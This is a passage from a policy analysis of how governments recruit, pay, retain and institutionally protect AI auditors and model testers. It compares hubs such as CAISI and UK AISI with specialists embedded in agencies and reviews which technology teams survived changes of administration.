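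AI oversight could use the same separation. OMB's 2025 memo requires an independent review, but the reviewer can report to the same director as the system's developers, even if that director wants the system deployed quickly. An auditor in the inspector general's office would be much better protected from that pressure. Large departments could therefore put some of their general AI auditors there, while the chief AI officer's specialists continued to help programme staff choose and fix tools. The auditors shouldn't also advise on those tools, because they would then be auditing their own advice.

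The separation has drawbacks. Staff tell a helpful colleague things they would never tell an inspector, and they tidy up when they know an inspection is coming. Agarwal and colleagues found that some banks improved their figures before a visit from the tougher federal supervisor. An inspector general also usually examines a system after something raises suspicion or as part of a planned review, which may be years after the agency started using it. Someone inside the VA's health service could have asked on the first day for a way to trace which records its chat tools had helped to write.

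### Rotation, cooling-off periods and the right to publish

A hub that tests frontier models can rotate its staff easily, because a tester who moves from one developer to another can keep using most of the same methods. Rotation is harder for an agency's auditors, because someone who moves from veterans' health to prisons can no longer use most of their subject knowledge. They can still move between programmes within a department. An auditor who has checked one benefits tool for two years could take over another, and a colleague whose reputation doesn't depend on the earlier findings could then recheck the first.

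A cooling-off period limits how officials can use their contacts for a while after they leave. At the SEC, senior officials can't appear before the commission for their new clients for one year, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), but they can still give advice behind the scenes. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business cites a POGO count of 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff disclosed plans to represent outsiders before the agency.

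Such a rule would do less for AI testing. A former tester is valuable to a developer mainly for knowing how the government tests models, and can share that without contacting the hub. The patent study also found that examiners were lenient before they left, which a rule about conduct after departure can discourage only by making the next job less attractive. Requiring testers to disclose job talks as soon as the talks start, and taking them off that company's models immediately, would help more. Even this wouldn't catch a tester who is only hoping for an offer, and the examiners were lenient towards firms that never hired them. Having a second person sign each finding, preferably someone with a career outside the AI industry, would provide some protection. A long ban on working for developers would be stronger but could put off the people the hub needs.

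Publication rights do the most to reduce a hub's dependence on companies, provided the rules are fixed in advance. If the hub decides case by case whether to publish, a company can object each time. A standing rule could require the hub to announce within, say, three months of a release which model it tested, for how long, whether it asked for changes and whether the developer made them. None of this information would help an attacker. If a company redacts a report, the hub should at least be able to say, as METR can, that the company removed important evidence. A government could also let an official outside the hub read the full text and reject redactions that protect the company's reputation instead of its secrets.

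A publication rule alone could backfire, because a developer that expected an embarrassing report could withhold its next model from review. The rule works much better with a legal right of access like the one the European Commission now has. Access is less of a problem when an agency audits its own AI, because the agency already has the data. In that case, the rule should protect the auditor from pressure to soften the report by sending it to the agency's head and the legislature on the same day.

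## Recruiting and keeping specialists

Rules that protect an auditor's findings only help if suitable people take the job. Governments struggle to hire and keep AI specialists, and a hub can offer these specialists different things than an agency can.

US agencies rarely ask for AI skills in job adverts. Brookings found that just over 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs listed since 2016 mentioned AI, slightly under 3 percent. The yearly number grew from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but agencies advertised only 160 full-time AI jobs between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 total may include jobs that weren't full-time, and one listing can fill a dozen posts or none. Some adverts for jobs meant to speed up an agency's use of AI don't mention AI or technology at all, so the people the agency wants may never see them.

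### Why specialists stay away or leave

LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a new federal recruitment programme, puts the ordinary federal hiring process at about 100 days and a security clearance at two to six months or more. A model tester who needs a clearance could wait roughly five to nine months if one follows the other, and most people with those skills can get another offer much sooner. Agencies can grant interim clearances, which let people start work while the full check continues, but seem to do so unevenly.

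The usual hiring process is also bad at spotting talent. Applicants rate their own expertise on a questionnaire, which *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an FAS essay by a former OMB official, calls "effectively worthless" for technical jobs. The Defense Department once rejected a nationally recognised programmer, at least at first, because the application described real skills without using the government's keywords. An applicant who knew the system could claim to be an expert in everything and nobody would check. It is better to have working specialists read the applications and run the interviews. This takes a lot of their time, which a hub can spare more easily than an agency with one technologist.

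A hub also has more room for promotion. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, lists five pay levels, so a researcher can be promoted several times without leaving the team. The only AI specialist in a small agency usually has to move into management or take a job elsewhere to advance. Brookings says federal technologists should have the same promotion prospects as other specialised staff. It also suggests "bridge" posts that combine technical work with policy or oversight. These would suit agencies well, since someone who can write a benefits rule and read the software's test results is most useful in the agency that pays the benefits.

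Isolation is harder for an agency to fix. A specialist who works alone has nobody to check a test design or point out a newer method. A hub solves this by giving specialists colleagues. The U.S. Digital Corps, a GSA programme for early-career technologists, also reduces isolation by giving fellows who work in agencies a shared base at GSA. One fellow was the only front-end engineer on a large project to modernise PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research, but still belonged to a group of about 70.

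The work itself also attracts specialists. LawAI thinks evaluating AI systems would draw strong recruits because the national security work offers experience they usually can't get outside government. According to its *Careers* page, UK AISI offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing and the freedom to publish. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that research there turns into policy unusually directly. He was encouraging people to apply, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic, but few agencies could make the same offer. If more developers release models without showing them to the institute first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute will test fewer models before release and appeal less to recruits.

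Agencies can instead attract specialists with a particular mission. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) describes two fellows who worked on federal oversight of the organ transplant system. They launched a public dashboard, after which fewer organs went to patients out of the official order, and moved critical safety data from contractors' systems into the government's own. Kuang runs the Digital Corps and chose his best examples, but the work would probably appeal to people who don't care much about frontier models. An agency can also offer a permanent post with some confidence, because transplants will still need oversight in ten years.

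The mission doesn't help much if managers block the work. Technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings it was important that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Without that, even talented people may choose the safe, conventional option. Anyone in government faces this risk, but an embedded specialist with a cautious boss has fewer people to appeal to.

### What governments pay

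The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into agencies for two years. According to Fortune (2025), most of its posts are at GS-13 and GS-14, two of the higher grades on the standard federal pay scale.

| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US Tech Force | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| US post that OPM approves as critical | Up to $253,100 |
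| US post in certain national security investment programmes | Up to $400,000 |
| UK AISI technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the top British salary is about $189,000, less than the top salary in an American programme aimed mainly at people early in their careers. *Research Engineer*, another of the British institute's adverts, gives the same range. At the highest level, almost half the pay is a "technical allowance" on top of a base salary of £74,605. The institute's pension contribution of about 29 percent is unusually generous, but it applies only to the base. The EU AI Office, as part of the European Commission, pays its staff on the EU institutions' common grades.

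AI companies pay far more than governments do for the skills that model testers need. OPM acknowledges in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) that even a salary of $253,100 hasn't kept pace with private pay for some exceptional skills. Suppose an engineer earns $250,000 a year in salary and $250,000 a year in company stock. A permanent government job at $200,000 would cut her pay by $300,000 a year. Promotions and a pension can't make up for that, so a government has to recruit people who care about more than money.

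The $400,000 ceiling in the table shows how much a government can offer specialists it badly wants. President Trump approved it in 2026 for up to 400 investment, engineering, financial and legal experts who will help expand supplies of critical minerals and other strategic goods. OPM says no earlier administration had sought and won such an approval. The Commerce Department is among the agencies that can use it, but only to hire dealmakers, not the model testers at CAISI. The law allows 800 critical-pay posts in total, so there may be room for testers too. CAISI would also need a bigger budget to hire them, because its whole budget would pay for only 25 people at $400,000 each.

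A hub is especially good at securing special pay. UK AISI's posts sit outside the British government's usual pay framework for digital staff because they need deep expertise in frontier AI, and the institute had to make that case only once, for one team. Ten regulators would each have to make it for one or two people, and each would end up with a technologist who earned more than her manager. American law favors hubs less, since any agency can ask the Office of Personnel Management to approve critical pay. But an agency has to know that it needs an exceptional person before it asks, and agencies with no technical staff are the least likely to know.

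### Central recruitment for agency jobs

The Tech Force tests whether a central body can find specialists for agencies to employ. OPM advertises the posts and assesses the applicants. Agencies then choose whom to hire, pay them and assign their work, so the recruits are embedded specialists.

The Tech Force is late but not failing. OPM wanted its first 1,000 hires in place by September 2026. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, an increase of nearly 90 a month. If that pace holds, the programme will reach 1,000 around May 2027 and then take on about 1,000 people a year, which was OPM's original aim.

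We can learn more about recruitment than about oversight from the programme's record. LawAI points out that its listed projects include using AI, building applications and modernising data, but not evaluating or monitoring AI. Engineers hired for other work, such as rebuilding a tax system, might still make good auditors later.

Some of the delay came after agencies had chosen whom to hire. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that new recruits took a long time to start. Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference, a rule that gives eligible veterans priority for federal jobs, had made hiring for the programme difficult. GSA temporarily put him on administrative leave because of the post. Newhouse (2026), in *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting*, quoted a workforce expert who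 similarly thought that many hiring rules had become "procedural hurdles" because nobody had updated them in decades.

FAS's essay describes problems with earlier attempts at shared recruitment. A central office advertised once, assessed everyone and listed the qualified candidates, and then each agency interviewed on its own timetable. Agencies often didn't trust the assessment and screened people again. Many hiring managers never heard that the list existed. Some agencies asked for candidates and then didn't hire any, and good applicants took other jobs while they waited. The method worked when the White House paid attention, as in the Biden administration's infrastructure programme, when OPM and seven agencies hired about 5,000 people. FAS recommends that agencies commit funded posts before the advert goes out, interview on the same days and have the power to make offers within 48 hours.

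Two older programmes show how much it matters whether a central body employs specialists itself or leaves hiring to agencies. For the Presidential Management Fellows, which OPM ran until 2025, OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire any of them. Over the programme's last ten years, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each one they hired, which probably discouraged hiring. In the Digital Corps, GSA consulted fellows and agencies, matched them, employed the fellows itself and lent them out for the length of the fellowship, so fellows had a job from the first day. The Digital Corps is much smaller, and a central employer needs money for every salary, but it avoided the stage at which the other programme lost half its people. The Tech Force looks more like the Presidential Management Fellows.

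The supply of applicants may also be shrinking. Only 7 percent of federal employees are under 30, and OPM wants at least 33 percent of new outside hires to be early-career, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. In November 2026 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, and the transport secretary urged students at a Texas university to consider government work. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, contrasted their appeal with the administration's own cuts to the workforce. Kupor now plans recruitment drives for particular departments, like the one OPM already runs with NASA (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The plan suggests that OPM expects some people who wouldn't sign up to work for "the government" to sign up to work on space flight or for another department.

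### How many stay

The most encouraging evidence on retention comes from the Digital Corps. Of the 71 fellows who graduated in summer 2026, 87 percent went on to full-time government jobs. The 2024 cohort had about 70 fellows, so few seem to have dropped out, unless the graduating class included people from other years. The fellows chose public service early in their careers, when the gap with private pay is smaller, so a senior model tester would be much harder to keep. The 87 percent also includes fellows who moved to another agency, which is good for the government but may leave the first agency without its specialist.

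UK AISI's careers page doesn't give a turnover rate, but it includes endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director. The institute was founded in 2023, so at least two of its most senior scientists have left in about three years. One of them, Irving, said he would stay on as an adviser. Departures like these are normal in research and may do little harm if the scientists' teams stay together.

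A turnover rate for USDS or 18F would be hard to interpret because both relied on fixed terms. It would count people who left on schedule after two good years the same as people who quit in frustration or were dismissed in 2025. It would be more useful to know how many people wanted to stay and couldn't. The first real evidence on this from the Tech Force will come in 2028, when its earliest recruits finish their terms.

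### The arithmetic of terms

If a team's size is steady, its headcount equals the number of people it hires each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. A government that wants to maintain a staff of 1,000 specialists therefore has to hire 500 a year if they stay two years, but only about 167 a year if they stay six.

Staff who leave sooner also spend a larger share of their time learning the job. If that takes six months, as in the example of the nuclear inspectors, 1,000 people on two-year terms do the work of 750 fully trained staff, while 1,000 people on six-year terms do the work of about 917. To match the second group with two-year terms, the government would need about 1,220 posts and would have to fill 610 of them every year.

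Slow hiring makes the difference larger. If each post stays empty for 100 days between one person and the next, the useful share falls to 66 percent for two-year terms and 88 percent for six-year ones. An agency with fixed terms can shorten this gap by recruiting before each term ends, but few agencies can predict when a career employee will resign.

All of this depends on specialists' skills staying current, which is doubtful in AI. Suppose that new arrivals are fully up to date and that their skills lose a fixed part of their original value each year. The table shows the useful work the government gets from each post, as a share of what a fully trained and up-to-date person would do.

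| Skill lost each year | Two-year stay | Six-year stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 92% |
| 5% | 70% | 77% |
| 8% | 68% | 68% |
| 15% | 61% | 47% |

The choice between short tours and long careers depends on how quickly specialists' skills go out of date. As an illustration, longer stays are better if skills lose less than about 8 percent of their value a year, and shorter stays are better if they lose more. The answer probably differs by job, because methods for testing frontier models can date within months, while an auditor's knowledge of a benefits system grows with time. A hub can slow the loss by giving its staff new models to work on, and UK AISI also gives its staff five days a year and a budget for learning. An embedded specialist who audits the same tool every year has to find other ways to keep up.

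### Short tours and careers

Short tours make recruitment easier because few people at an AI company would give up their careers for the civil service, but some would come for two years. According to MeriTalk, Kupor's pitch is that they can do good for the country while advancing their careers. Companies can nominate their own staff, who then take unpaid leave or resign. If the engineer in the earlier example took leave and her company let her stock keep vesting, government service would cost her $50,000 a year instead of $300,000.

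This arrangement works well for rebuilding a tax system but much less well for oversight. Federal rules bar employees from taking official action that could unduly benefit them financially. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among the Tech Force's first partners, according to OPM, and an engineer who kept stock in one of them might have to avoid working on its models. She might also hope to return to the company, which is a reason for caution even after she sells the stock. So the arrangement that makes short tours affordable keeps many of the people who know most about frontier models from testing the ones they know best.

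Supporters of permanent posts worry mostly about what happens after each group of fixed-term staff leaves. Brookings argues that permanent technologists keep knowledge and working relationships in the government and help short-term colleagues with matters such as purchasing rules. The Federation of American Scientists objects that fixed terms and special salary exceptions have let Congress and other policymakers avoid fixing the ordinary civil service system. It wants hiring a technologist to be as easy as hiring a lawyer. The criticism is fair, but an agency that needs a model tester this year can't wait for civil service reform.

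LawAI suggests keeping career staff up to date by sending some of them to Tech Force's partner companies for a year or two. They would return with current skills and, unlike industry recruits, would already know their agency. This is a good idea for auditors of the government's own systems, but it would be riskier for model testers, who might later have to criticise a company they had worked for.

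Letting people come for two years and then stay would combine much of what both sides want. If 87 percent of fellows stayed on, as in the Digital Corps, and remained for another four years on average, the average stay would be about 5.5 years, and the government would need only about 180 new people a year to fill 1,000 posts. If a quarter stayed, it would need about 333. Either number would be much easier to recruit than the 500 needed if everyone left after two years, and people would still have to commit to only two years at the start.

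Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a House bill in November 2026 that would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). When the Tech Force began, he welcomed the new interest in technologists but objected that the administration had just spent a year forcing out thousands of them (*Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*). Because this Congress ends in January 2027, he will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

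The president could do something similar without Congress. LawAI recommends an executive order that would let people who complete the Tech Force take ordinary federal jobs without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. It suggests that the right last three years, so that participants could work in industry for a while and still return easily. But they could use the right only if an agency had a permanent post and the money to pay for it.

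## What survives a change of administration

If a president used an executive order to let Tech Force graduates move into permanent jobs, the next president could revoke it on the first day in office. Many of the bodies that specialists work for are just as easy to undo, because they depend on an official's decision instead of a law. The table compares seven cases by what each depended on.

| Body | What it depended on | What happened |
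|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | A 1972 law and yearly money from Congress | Congress stopped the money in 1995 |
| 18F | A decision by GSA's leaders, and fees from agencies | GSA closed it on March 1, 2025 |
| USDS | A presidential decision, with money from Congress | President Trump turned it into the DOGE Service in January 2025 |
| GDS | Decisions by ministers, and the UK budget | Successive governments kept it and changed its powers |
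| CAISSI | A decision by the Commerce Department, and a small budget | The Trump administration kept it and renamed it twice |
| Chief AI officers | OMB memos | The Trump administration kept them and changed their purpose |
| Inspectors general | A 1978 law | The offices remain, but the president dismissed many of their heads |

### Why governments closed some teams and kept others

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a much stronger legal basis than 18F or USDS. Congress created it by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology, under a board split evenly between the parties. By 1995 it had roughly 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Republicans had just won both chambers after promising a smaller government, and they wanted to cut Congress's own budget first. They said that GAO and other bodies could do the same work, and some complained that OTA's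 studies arrived too late to help with legislation. Defenders answered that closing OTA would save very little and make members rely more on lobbyists for technical advice.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in September 1995, but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out.

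18F had the opposite problem. It was funded by fees and a GSA fund, so it didn't need a yearly vote in Congress, but no law required GSA to have such a team. It began with strong backers, including Dan Tangherlini, then head of GSA. Eaves and Hartley concluded that it flourished under supportive leaders and became vulnerable when their support faded. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who was leading DOGE, described the team on X as "deleted". GSA closed it a month later, and the official who ran its parent division told staff that the agency's leaders and the administration had judged it "non-critical".

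Some people on the right had also called 18F a nest of left-wing activists, which Eaves and Hartley deny. They found the closure odd for an administration that wanted to save money and said it valued technologists, and they asked why GSA hadn't reformed the team instead. GSA could have made a better case for closing 18F, which had lost money in its early years and been slow to fix its management. 18F also had few defenders. Contractors had lobbied against it from the start, and some agencies had never wanted its help.

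Some of 18F's products outlived it. 18F had handed Login.gov and Cloud.gov, a hosting service for government websites, to its parent division. This made the team easier to close, because GSA could do so without switching off anything agencies relied on.

USDS was closer to power, which made it more useful to a new president. On January 20, 2025, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, moved it out of OMB and had it report to his chief of staff. Its stated aims were to modernise federal technology, cut spending and remove bureaucracy.

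Some US Digital Service (USDS) staff were hopeful at first, and several had guessed that DOGE would come to them, since both groups wanted to bring private-sector skills into government. Scripps News' *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service*, based on interviews with seven current and former employees, reports that DOGE representatives held 15-minute interviews and asked people which colleagues they liked and which might not be worth keeping. On February 14 DOGE fired about a third of the staff by email from an anonymous account, and later that month another 21 resigned together, refusing to help "dismantle critical public services" (Goldman 2025, *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*). USDS had about 160 employees when Trump took office and 79 by March 14.

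Most of these accounts come from people who had just lost or left their jobs, so their judgement of DOGE's motives is somewhat less reliable. The evidence for the change in legal position doesn't depend on them. One former employee told Scripps News that DOGE "just wanted the container". USDS came with White House email addresses and a place near the president. After the move, the government also argued that the unit no longer had to answer public requests for its records, though a judge ordered it to comply. Trump didn't need Congress for any of this, because Congress had funded USDS without defining its purpose in law.

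DOGE itself turned out to depend on Musk's backing. He led it for four months, and by January 2026 Brookings described its status as unclear.

Britain's GDS had no law establishing it either, and it also began with a patron, the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude. Maude and GDS's founding director both left their posts in 2015. Later governments never closed GDS, but they took away its responsibility for data policy, then moved its strategy and standards work to a separate office, and finally reunited most of these functions under the old name.

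GDS runs GOV.UK, which every department uses, so a minister who wanted to abolish GDS would first have to find someone else to run the site. British ministers also bring in few political appointees, and most senior officials stay when the government changes. Both are good reasons to expect a British hub to last longer than an American one. But GDS's 15 years are weaker evidence than they seem, because Conservative prime ministers led every government from 2010 to 2024, so GDS has been through only one change of ruling party.

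After the same election, the new Labour government kept Britain's AI institute, which a Conservative government had founded in 2023. In 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name.

### Three names in three years

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is harder to classify than any of these because nobody has tried to close it. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but left the institute alone until June, when, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the administration gave CAISI the new task of examining Chinese models for censorship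 and Communist Party talking points.

The trouble in 2026 began in April, when Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and removed him four days into the job. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a more specific explanation from the Washington Post, that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The two accounts don't contradict each other.

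His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In early November he was still doing both jobs, and by then the centre had its third name, CAISSI.

In May, between the two departures, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's order on classified testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to The Wall Street Journal, whose sources were anonymous.

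Members of both parties objected. In a June 26 letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's cybersecurity skills but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the removals, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, since it had reportedly stopped publishing those results.

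CAISI kept publishing some work during the pause. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, five weeks after news of the pause. NIST has since listed the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an item on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, and two guidance documents, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. All three models are Chinese, which fits the fear that the centre may publish bad news about foreign companies more readily than about American ones. The pause didn't create that pattern, though, because the two evaluations CAISI released before June were also of Chinese models, both from DeepSeek.

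According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with the centre said it had kept testing frontier models throughout. It also kept some highly regarded staff, including Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who heads its safety work. Transformer judged that the administration had sidelined the centre without threatening its existence. In June, for example, the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government used export controls to take the model offline. White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president settled the matter, and the tests apparently had little effect on them.

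### Moving closer to the president

Two former officials described to the Associated Press an informal reporting line from the centre to the White House. The arrangement has critics, but ABC News reported that its defenders argue being closer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

Their argument has some support in Britain. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, though neither has regulatory powers. It is also much better funded, and it isn't clear whether the influence or the funding came first, since a team with more money and staff produces more findings that a prime minister would want to hear.

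The American record gives more reason for caution. USDS was closer to the White House than any other technology team, and the new president took it over on his first day. Patrons also leave their posts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had already moved to an advisory council and that Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, was about to leave. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the two officials whom Budd asked to protect CAISI's publications, left the administration in November, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026).

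Trump has meanwhile created another centre, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. He announced it in a social media post on October 4, 2026. Its members include the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor of OPM, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). When the AP later asked about CAISSI, the White House mentioned the Force in its reply.

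Senior officials who report directly to the president can quickly settle a dispute between agencies, which CAISSI can't do. But all four of these officials already have demanding jobs, and a president can announce a body in a post and end it the same way. If the Force started directing the testers' work, the next president would probably see the testers as part of the previous president's project.

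### Whether embedding protects specialists

Embedding did little to protect newly hired specialists. The probationary period, when dismissal is easiest, lasts up to three years at some agencies. The Biden administration had planned 750 hires in AI and related work by September 2025, and at least a quarter of the federal AI jobs advertised since 2016 were posted in 2024 or later. Many of the people with the newest skills therefore had the least protection when the cuts began in February 2025. According to Brookings, dismissals and resignations reduced the federal workforce by about 250,000, including both new and experienced technologists. Brookings couldn't establish how many AI specialists lost their jobs, so nobody can say whether those in agencies did better or worse than those in hubs.

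Congress designed the offices of inspectors general to withstand pressure, but on January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the inspectors general because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

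One of the 17 removed inspectors general ran the office at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That office kept working, and in 2026 it published its critical review of the VA's AI chat tools. So the 1978 law failed to protect the person in charge but did preserve an independent office with its own staff, at least at the VA. A new inspector general who remembers the removal may choose subjects more cautiously, and outsiders could not easily see that.

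Agencies full of experts have also come under tighter political control. The Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has lost 42.9 percent of its senior career leaders since December 2024, compared with an average of nearly 30 percent across the government. The CDC now has 12 political appointees who didn't need Senate confirmation, up from one between 2009 and 2018. Political appointees have withheld studies from the CDC's research bulletin, and the FDA directed its scientists to withdraw peer-reviewed papers that had found no significant safety concerns with two vaccines. At the National Science Foundation, which funds research, a member of the independent board said the administration had dismissed all 22 members, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science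 Foundation*.

The Partnership is a nonprofit that campaigns for a stronger civil service, and some of the leaders it counts may have retired for ordinary reasons. Supporters of closer control also argue on principle that voters elect a president, not scientists, to run these agencies. But the cases of withheld research matter for AI because a specialist who finds that a health agency's software is unsafe would report through the same managers, and would need someone above them willing to publish the finding.

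The chief AI officers and the yearly inventories of AI uses survived, and they had advantages that the digital teams lacked. Trump's first administration started the inventories in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, though only for five years. The officers cost little because most were existing officials with a second title, and the new administration could use them to spread AI faster.

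The oversight posts survived partly by changing from what Denford and colleagues call "governance-led adoption" under Biden to "adoption-led governance" under Trump. Reformers could help such a post last by making it cheap and useful to both parties, but a president who finds it useful for another purpose will keep it without its oversight role.

### The odds of losing everyone

Suppose a government has 100 AI specialists and each change of administration brings a 20 percent chance that the new leaders close any given team, independently of the others. After one change, an average of 80 specialists will remain whether all 100 work in one hub or in ten agency teams of ten. But the hub either keeps everyone or loses everyone, whereas the agencies lose everyone only if all ten teams close, and the chance of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million.

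That calculation assumes the ten closures are unrelated, which was plainly untrue in 2025. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a government-wide cut that closes every team, wherever it sits, the hub's chance of losing everyone rises to 28 percent. The general cut accounts for 10 points of that, and the hub's own closure, at 20 percent of the remaining 90, accounts for the other 18. The chance that the agencies lose everyone rises from almost nothing to 10 percent.

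| | One hub | Ten teams | One hub, with a risk of a general cut | Ten teams, with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff left on average | 80 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Chance that everyone stays | 80% | 11% | 72% | 10% |
| Chance that everyone goes | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 28% | 10% |

Spreading specialists across agencies still cuts the risk of losing them all by almost two-thirds. But even without a general cut, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten agencies loses its team, and that agency may be the one with the riskiest AI.

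The gap between the two designs grows with time. If closed teams are not rebuilt, a hub has a 51 percent chance of lasting through three changes of administration. The chance that all ten agency teams would be gone by then is about 1 in 1,300, leaving aside government-wide cuts.

The figure of 20 percent is a guess, and it probably isn't the same for both designs. A new president can attack a hub by name in a speech or take it over. Closing a team of ten in the Labor Department would attract little publicity, but its managers could let it shrink by not replacing people who leave, and few outsiders would notice. The remaining staff could also do more in some teams than in others. One remaining auditor in a benefits agency can still audit benefits software, while a frontier-testing group of 100 would struggle with only ten people left.

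Teams in separate agencies can also share a weak point. Chief AI officers work in dozens of agencies, but their positions all depend on one OMB memo, and OMB could abolish them with another. For their risks to be separate, the teams would need different legal foundations and different budgets. A specialist whose job comes from a road-safety law and one whose job comes from a banking law are much less likely to lose their posts at the same time.

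### Laws, money and protection from dismissal

Transformer reports that the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026. The bill would write CAISSI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with testing for danger. Some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors of AI companies.

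The smaller bill would make the centre harder to abolish or turn into something else, as happened to USDS. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thought the extra money would let the centre do roughly its present work a little better. But the law as described would probably not have saved Burns's job or stopped the June pause, since neither changed the centre's purpose. To prevent another pause, Congress would have to require the centre to publish by a deadline and limit what it may leave out to a short list. An administration could still violate that requirement, as one broke the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but it would have to do so openly and defend itself in court.

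Unfinished bills lapse in January 2027, when Democrats also take control of the Senate. The letters from Budd and Khanna suggest that a narrow bill could attract both parties.

Multi-year funding would help protect a hub from a different threat, a hostile vote in Congress. CAISSI had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a two-year loan. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the year it covers, so a hub funded year by year has to plan its testing before anyone knows which models will exist. Funding for four or five years would carry it through one hostile vote of the kind that ended OTA, but it wouldn't stop a hostile executive. 18F didn't need Congress's yearly vote, and GSA closed it anyway. To outlast both kinds of opponent, a hub needs both a law, which 18F lacked, and lasting funding, which OTA lacked.

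Lawmakers used to make regulators independent by allowing the president to remove their leaders only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection violated the separation of powers at the FTC, and it overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The case followed Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. Members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over similar removals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

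The majority reasoned that people who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, so that voters can hold the president responsible. Chief Justice John Roberts left some exceptions. He accepted that some offices Congress creates, such as the Federal Reserve, have no executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). He also wrote that Congress may set up "independent agencies to assist it with its functions" (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

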